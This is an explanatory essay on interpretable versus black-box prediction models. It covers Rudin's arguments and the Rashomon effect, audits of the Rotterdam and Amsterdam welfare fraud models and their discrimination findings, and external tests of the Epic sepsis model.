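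Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may not reflect how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race may reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it concluded from its own linear model that COMPAS depended on race.

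The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. TreeSHAP values are exact for a given reference, not imitations, but they reveal little about what the model would do with a slightly different record, as Günther and colleagues proved. An additive model can provide that information if its owner publishes the curves. The applicant who knew only that a debt ratio of 0.45 added 0.8 could then look up what 0.44 would add.

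Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out how serious the current offence is, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Some judges may not know it is left out, but they could see that in a readable model.

For comparison, Rudin presents a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is strong evidence that the courts don't need 130 factors, but weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because COMPAS, as Rudin notes, was designed by experts and would be readable if its owner published it.

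A closer test came in 2018, when FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts credit default and explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model from her own team won a prize. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, since a regulator could see how much accuracy the company gains from the black box.

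*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends the combination that Rudin rejects. In its experiments, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model built from splines (smooth curves) had 0.900, and a predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations had 0.895. The paper concludes that a user can keep the accurate model and lose little of what a readable one would have shown. This is a fair reply to the claim that explanations convey almost nothing, but the experiments measure how well the explanations predict outcomes overall, and a refused applicant needs to know whether one particular explanation is right. The gap of 0.017 between the black box and the additive model may also overstate how much worse a readable model has to perform, because splines did worse than boosted curves on the pneumonia data.

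### Why a readable model may exist

Rudin attributes such results to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit equally well. Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Of the about 140,000 possible choices, many usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He shows three such equations, which have almost no variables in common.

Breiman nevertheless believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his tests, a forest reduced the error rate for recognising letters from 12.4% to 3.4%.

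Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same effect. They define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is at most θ above that of the best one. If the best error is 0.20 and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with an error of 0.21 or less. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a complex model and every model close to it. If every complex model has a model from a simpler class close to it, the set must also contain a simple model, whose training error is therefore within θ of the best.

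Finding that model can be very hard, but an easy check can suggest that the search may be worthwhile. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large. Semenova and colleagues found in all 52 datasets they examined that, as they allowed more complex models, the error first fell and then levelled off, while the proportion of good models shrank.

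*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces the effect to noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, one of two loan applicants with the same file may default because of bad luck. Noise makes complex models more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data, so developers have to use simpler models, a larger share of which perform well.

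In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because his idea of a simple model was too narrow. He seems to have considered only linear models and trees built by a greedy program from 1984, when computers were too weak to search for better trees. Newer programs can find much better small trees. Rudin claims that simple models can match complex ones on noisy problems. She accepts that complex models win on problems like recognizing letters, where a picture almost always has one correct answer. Breiman's results partly fit this distinction. The forest improved greatly on letters, but on a diabetes dataset it reduced the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%. But on a small dataset of glass samples, it reduced the error from 30.4% to 22.0%, so a high error rate alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model will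 be about as accurate as a complex one.

The theory makes a readable model likely under certain conditions, but a "simpler" model in the mathematics is one from a smaller class of functions, which is not always easier to read. The Rashomon effect also applies to readable models. Breiman's three equations are all easy to follow, yet they differ on which variables matter. A bank choosing among equally accurate scorecards would therefore face the same partly arbitrary choice as one choosing among boosted models.

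Additive models are harder to read when the input is an image. A photograph with 150,528 numbers would need 150,528 curves, each about the brightness of one point in one colour. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images, called prototypes. To classify a bird, it might score how closely the head resembles a clay-colored sparrow's head and the throat a sparrow's throat, then use a weighted sum of these scores to determine the answer. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network still computes the similarities from its embeddings, so the person may not be able to tell whether a match came from the shape of the head or the colour of the background.

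### What readability costs in accuracy

For tabular data, recent benchmarks mostly find that readable models are less accurate, though often only slightly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested additive models and XGBoost on 24 datasets. The paper's new readable model lets a feature's curve depend on the values of other features. It closed a median of 31% of the gap between purely additive models and XGBoost in classification and 37% in regression (predicting a quantity), so most of the gap typically remained.

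The size of the accuracy gap depends on the data and on which readable model is used. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, led in regression, but classification had no such predictable ranking. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that its own neural network, which has a readable curve for each feature, performed about as well as its black-box counterpart, but the paper tested it on only eight datasets.

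Choosing a readable model can lose more accuracy in lending. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared logistic regression with boosted trees and neural networks on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and the neural network 0.792. Out of 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the network would rank about six more correctly than logistic regression. Logistic regression can fit only straight lines, so an EBM might recover part of the difference. On the readmission data, switching from straight lines to curves raised the AUC by 0.027.

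Alcarva also measured how the models treated a disadvantaged group. The logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, but it produced favourable outcomes for this group at only 0.67 times the rate for others. A loan officer could have read every weight in that regression without noticing the disparity. The neural network's ratio was 0.58. A correction during training raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, making the model fairer by this measure and more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression.

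## The welfare fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used machine learning to select welfare cases for closer review. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used boosted trees to rank people who already received benefits. In 2023, Amsterdam tried a readable model, an EBM called Smart Check, on people applying for benefits. Both cities abandoned their models over discrimination. They also gave journalists far more access than governments usually do, so outsiders can see what difference the readable model made.

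Dutch officials had reason to be careful. According to the Pulitzer Center article *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and it fell in 2021 because of the scandal.

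### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

The consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences developed the Rotterdam model with the city's staff. The city's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), describes an early problem with the data. For many features, the files held only the values recorded after an investigation had ended, so a model using them would have predicted wrongdoing partly from what the investigators had found. Without those features, the model did no better than random selection. The team had to request older records, and ended up with 44 tables covering about 80,000 people.

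In a 2017 pilot, the city re-examined 151 recipients with high scores. It ended the benefit or reclaimed money in about 40% of these cases, compared with 30% in a randomly selected control group. It ended the benefit in 22% of the cases, compared with 9% in the control group. The team estimated that 3,000 such re-examinations a year would save about €2 million.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, later analysed the version that the city used in 2020 and 2021. This model has 315 features and 500 trees with up to nine comparisons each, so it can make about as many different comparisons as Luzio's credit model. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the model's output, a score between 0 and 1. Anyone in the top tenth could face an investigation, and the city selected about 1,000 people a year on average. The features included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of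 a person's last relationship, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance.

The city and its critics give different accounts of what happens to people selected for re-examination. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam insists that a re-examination is a periodic interview and not a fraud investigation. It says that interviewers follow the same procedure however a person was selected, and mostly find mistakes that need correcting. Lighthouse Reports found that some people only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. Lighthouse Reports also describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly. She had done nothing wrong,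 but the investigations harmed her mental and physical health.

### How journalists obtained the model

The reporters sent more than 100 records requests to agencies in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only city that agreed to share its code. It also released a list of the model's features and their importance, the model's performance evaluations and a handbook for the city's data scientists. The reporters obtained the trained model file later, when the city faced possible court action.

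Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a histogram for each feature. The journalists found that the city had left the actual records in the page's source code, one row per person, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, then decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

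The code showed how the city had trained the model and included a script for testing whether the model selected some groups too often. The city admitted it had not used the script, but said other internal checks had found bias. The model file let the journalists score any record. The training data gave them realistic records to score and showed which kinds of people the model had few examples of.

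### Changing one feature for everyone

The journalists first compared real groups by scoring everyone in the training data and counting how many men and women had high scores. This comparison shows who gets high scores, but not which features raise the scores. Women might score higher because more of them have children, for example, even if the trees never use gender.

To isolate gender, the journalists ran a second test:

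1. They copied the dataset twice, so that every person appeared in both copies.
2. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and to female in the other, and left the other features unchanged.
3. They scored both copies with the city's model.
4. They compared the share of each copy above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the score that the top tenth of the original records had reached.

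Men were underrepresented above the threshold by a factor of 0.90 and women overrepresented by a factor of 1.13. About 9.0% of the records passed the threshold when they listed the person as a man and 11.3% when they listed the person as a woman, so selection was 1.25 times as likely for women. Because a person's two records differ only in gender, gender must have caused any difference between their scores. The test needs neither Shapley values nor a reference person, and a reader can follow it without knowing how boosting works.

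The journalists had to change some features together. For example, a person recorded as having three children can't also be recorded as not being a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data.

### What the tests found

The two tests sometimes gave quite different results. Among the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other features that differ between men and women must have partly offset the effect of gender. Parents showed the opposite pattern. They were overrepresented in the real high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the overrepresentation therefore came from features that tend to accompany parenthood, and an auditor who ran only the second test would have missed it.

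Language had a larger effect. About 20 features recorded a person's languages and command of Dutch. When the journalists changed all the proficiency features from good to poor, selection became about 2.2 times as likely. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination based on origin. The city eventually agreed that these features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but added that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. Another feature used a different code for each of 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain, and the model gave them high scores disproportionately often.

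Age affected the score most. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, so the higher scores for young people were based on very little data.

The journalists then changed several features at once to create profiles. In one, they turned everyone into a woman with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial problems. Such a person was almost three times as likely to be above the threshold as a man with the opposite characteristics. When they turned everyone into a migrant mother, more than 26% of the records were above the threshold, over five times the share when everyone was a single Dutch man. These profiles combine features that had already raised scores in the earlier tests. They show how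 much the model's scores could differ between two people, but not the typical gap between migrants and other recipients.

### How accurate the model was, and what the test left open

According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. In a random sample, the city found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. A 50% improvement would raise this to about 32%, so roughly two in three selected people would still have been investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Lighthouse Reports consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh given the results of the 2017 pilot, but a small advantage over chance is weak justification for searching people's homes.

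The city did not release the labels, so the journalists couldn't tell whether the women or young people with high scores had broken rules more often than others. If they had, a model designed to find violations would be expected to rank them higher. But higher recorded rates would not prove that these groups broke rules more often, because the training cases came partly from anonymous tips and from campaigns that targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. People whom the city checks more often have more chances to be caught.

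The training data also overrepresented people who had broken a rule. About half had done so, compared with 21% in the random sample, so scores in the training set were higher than in the city as a whole. Almost half of the records in the migrant mother profile counted as high-risk under an estimate of the lower threshold that would apply to all recipients. Some of the altered records were also unrealistic, such as one for a person over 60 with a young child. Permutation importance has the same problem. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones and mostly got similar results, but those tests altered features in the same way.

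Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. The city said it had changed the selection of features four times and still could not remove the bias. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, although the Pulitzer Center article credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the city to suspend it. By September 2023, the city had also paused work on a successor.

An independent committee then considered which features such a model could use. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out its advice for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit. The committee accepted the use of age and missed appointments as features, and accepted risk profiling itself under strict conditions. It rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, visits to a psychologist and caseworkers' judgments of assertiveness. It also concluded that boosted trees like Rotterdam's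 are too complex to meet the requirement that a city explain its selection to residents. Amsterdam's choice of an EBM looked like an improvement in that respect.

### Amsterdam's readable model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first review, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

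The city trained the EBM on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality, age or postcode. An application with a score above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy" and went to an investigator.

People without technical training can discuss a short list of features. In late 2021, the city presented the model to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to the use of year of birth, among other things, and the developers removed it and several other features. But the council also rejected the whole project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, but the city went ahead with testing.

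The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, according to Lighthouse Reports. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

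In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam warned that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check didn't use age, gender or nationality, but other features can be correlated with nationality. Rotterdam's flipping test would have missed such correlations, because nationality wasn't an input and changing it would have left an applicant's score the same.

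The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Four measures of the same errors

Whether Smart Check was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on how one counts the errors. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

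| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not merit investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged applicants | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

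The groups also differed in the data: about 60% of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, compared with about 47% of Dutch applicants. These shares can be calculated from the error rates. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.68, which was 43.88% of those who did not merit investigation. About 40 therefore did not merit it (17.68 ÷ 0.4388), and the other 60 did. The same calculation gives the share for Dutch applicants. Both shares are close to the one in the training data, so the figures probably describe past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

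The conflict follows from this difference. Let p be the share of a group that merits investigation, FDR the false discovery rate, and TPR the share of cases meriting investigation that the model finds. The false positive rate (FPR) is then always

FPR = p/(1 - p) × FDR/(1 - FDR) × TPR

Suppose an improved model had an FDR of 35% and a TPR of 50% in both groups. With p at 0.60 for non-Dutch and 0.47 for Dutch applicants, the false positive rates would be about 40% and 24%. A flag would be equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be much more likely to get one. To equalise the false positive rates as well, the model would have to find a smaller share of the non-Dutch cases that merit investigation.

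An imperfect model can't make all of these measures equal when the groups differ in p. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. This is slightly overstated, because a more accurate model could reduce several gaps at once, and a perfect one would have no wrong flags in either group. The value of p also depended on past investigators' judgments, so nobody could be sure how large the difference between the groups really was.

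Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to divide the burden of unjustified investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. This was a reasonable choice for a city worried about harassing innocent people, but it was a political decision that the city could not have settled by reading the model.

### Reweighting the past

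To reduce the gap, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had merited investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to cases from the other two groups.

Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had merited investigation, but only 40 of 100 Western ones. Weighting the 60 non-Western applicants who merited investigation by 0.83 and the 40 who didn't by 1.25 would make the two groups count equally. For Western applicants, weighting the 40 who merited investigation by 1.25 and the 60 who didn't by 0.83 would do the same, which would remove the link between nationality and the label. Nationality isn't an input to the EBM, but the model's curves for features correlated with nationality would change, because cases with larger weights have more influence on each small tree.

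This worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfairness towards a smaller group, such as migrant women.

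### The bias reverses in the live pilot

The city planned to start running the model on live applications in March 2023, but sources disagree about when it ran. The official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, a City of Amsterdam project overview gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, whereas in the first test the model had done so with men and non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and that it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding cases that merited investigation.

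The City of Amsterdam's overview is more favourable. It states that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports seems more convincing on performance, because it uses detailed results calculated by the city, while the overview gives no figures. But the overview may be right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, a gap that could well be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 195 and 160, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

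One cause of the extra investigations was the mix of cases in the training data. More than half of them had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of cases. The threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If the share of cases meriting investigation falls from 50% to 7% and nothing else changes, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives a probability of about 9%. A threshold that looked like better than even odds would therefore have sent many people to investigators on weak evidence.

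The city could have corrected the EBM's scores by subtracting 2.59 from the model's constant, or left the scores alone and raised the threshold from 0.56 to about 0.94. Neither change would have altered the order of the applicants, so neither would have explained or reliably removed the new bias against women and Dutch nationals.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

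Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own tests had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this decision uncomfortable because the old process has many of the same problems. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always said the old process was discriminatory too.

### What the readable form changed

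Smart Check's readable form helped people discuss the model before the city used it on anyone. Benefit recipients could object to particular features, and journalists could work out how an invented applicant would score. The readable form was less helpful for revealing the bias. The asthma problem in the pneumonia data was visible because asthma was a feature and doctors knew that it should not lower the risk. Smart Check had no curve for nationality, and nobody knows nearly as well how much a second address should raise the probability of an error in an application. The city found the bias by comparing errors between groups, which it could have done just as well with boosted trees.

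A readable model also could not correct flaws in the labels it learned from. The city admitted that deciding whether to label a past case investigation-worthy involved subjective judgment. If caseworkers had applied that label more readily to some groups, the EBM would have learned the pattern. A person could have read every curve correctly and still not known whether it reflected applicants' mistakes or caseworkers' prejudices.

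Amsterdam did better partly because of choices that were separate from the EBM, including its tests, its consultation and its willingness to stop after a few months. The choice of features was separate too. Rotterdam could have trained boosted trees on 15 features without gender or language, and Amsterdam could have put all 315 of Rotterdam's features into an EBM.

### What access made possible

In Rotterdam, the journalists had the model and the records but not the outcomes, so they could measure the effect of any feature but couldn't compare errors between groups. In Amsterdam, they had several versions of the model and could compare errors, but they couldn't see individual records. They wrote tests, which the city ran on its own computers, and received only totals for eight demographic divisions. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and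 the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Researchers can also reuse published material. For a Delft bachelor's thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) trained new boosted models on the artificial Rotterdam records and found that reweighting and other corrections reduced the differences between 13 profiles. But without real labels, Versluis couldn't measure how accurate the corrected models were.

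Such access remains rare. Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes US agencies that ignored records requests or withheld test results as proprietary. Lawyers in Michigan were still unsure whether they had seen the full algorithm behind a system that had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, ten years after the state introduced it. (Feathers also writes that Rotterdam used its model to deny people benefits, but the model only ranked them for investigation.)

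In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest municipalities, including Rotterdam and Amsterdam, for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline, and the group concluded that the cities still provide too little information about their algorithms. In France, the national welfare agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. As of June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities.

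## The Epic sepsis model, tested by outsiders

Journalists had to ask Rotterdam for its model before they could test it. Hospitals can more easily test the software they buy, because their records contain both its scores and each patient's outcome. Researchers at several US hospitals used such records to test the Epic sepsis model, although its developer kept the formula secret.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model computes a score between 0 and 100 from whatever a patient's record contains at that moment. If the score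 reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts the staff. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published their test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in June 2021. They wrote that nobody had adequately evaluated the model until then.

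### A readable formula that nobody outside could read

The first version is a penalised logistic regression, which is trained with a penalty that keeps its weights small. The pneumonia researchers chose the same kind of model because they could correct a single weight. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built its model from 405,000 patient encounters. A doctor with the list of weights could have worked out what each item in the record added to a score, so the first version was a black box only because Epic kept it proprietary. Epic said in 2021 that its accuracy figures and training information were on a website for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

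The second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees with 66 features. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' data, so two hospitals may have different trees. Full details of its development are again available only to customers. Publishing the trees would help less than publishing the first version's weights, for the same reasons as with credit models.

### What the Michigan test found

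Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites.

The study's abstract gives enough detail to work out what this means for 1,000 hospital stays (rounded so that the rows and columns add up):

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
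| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raised the chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, while no alert lowered it only to 5.4%. In about five of the 22 correctly flagged cases, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. An alert was most likely to help in these cases, and the model flagged 38 patients for each of them.

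Epic disputed the conclusions. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company argued Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Epic is right about the threshold, but with a higher one the model would have missed even more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The AUC also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

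The sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65, although the results varied greatly between hospitals.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 14:00. The order enters the record, the score rises from 4 to 7, and an alert goes out at 14:15. At 14:55 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation that counts every score before 14:55 would credit the model with a 40-minute warning, even though the doctor ordered antibiotics 15 minutes before the alert.

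Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the input. The first Epic model was open to it because it used antibiotics as a feature. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a certain point and moved that point earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
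|---|---|---|---|
| until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors place when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues used each type of order separately as the cut-off, the AUC fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53, and hardly changed for fluids.

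Part of the drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay, rather than because of leakage. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment. If having less data caused that drop of 0.09, leakage would account for only about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15. Whatever the cause, a score that is no better than guessing before treatment begins can't help doctors start treatment sooner.

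An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published findings that it benefits patients. One such study, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the hospital may have begun to detect milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, and alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 50 who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number of patients die.

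### How the problem could stay hidden

A hospital that compared each patient's highest score with the final diagnosis would have measured an AUC of 0.87 and probably been satisfied. To find the problem, someone had to know when clinicians placed their orders and suspect that those orders affected the score. A list of the model's inputs would have raised that suspicion. A doctor who also had the weights could have seen how much antibiotics added to the score and asked what the model was predicting, as doctors did with the asthma rule.

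The measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-led the 2021 study, says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition relied on billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Billing codes record what clinicians diagnosed, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may count as a patient without sepsis. The codes also don't normally give the hour at which sepsis began, so they can't be used to identify scores that came too late to be useful. Readers can't detect these problems from the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 alone.

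### Does the second version do better?

Epic trained the second version to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition. Researchers usually apply this definition to hospital records by looking for a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) together with signs of organ damage. A 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi, cited by Dutta and colleagues, found that the second version had an AUC of 0.90 in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the first.

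Three broader tests followed in 2026, each covering several hospitals and including inpatients as well as emergency patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered four health systems that had tuned the model to their own patients. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the standard version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals.

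| Test | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These results are close to Epic's own figures for the new version, which Dutta and colleagues give as 0.84 to 0.88. Wong, Currey and colleagues give 0.83 to 0.86, based on a video call with two Epic employees. The fairest comparison of the old and new versions comes from the four health systems, where both scored the same patients. The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold.

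The new version also seems to depend much less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order didn't lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

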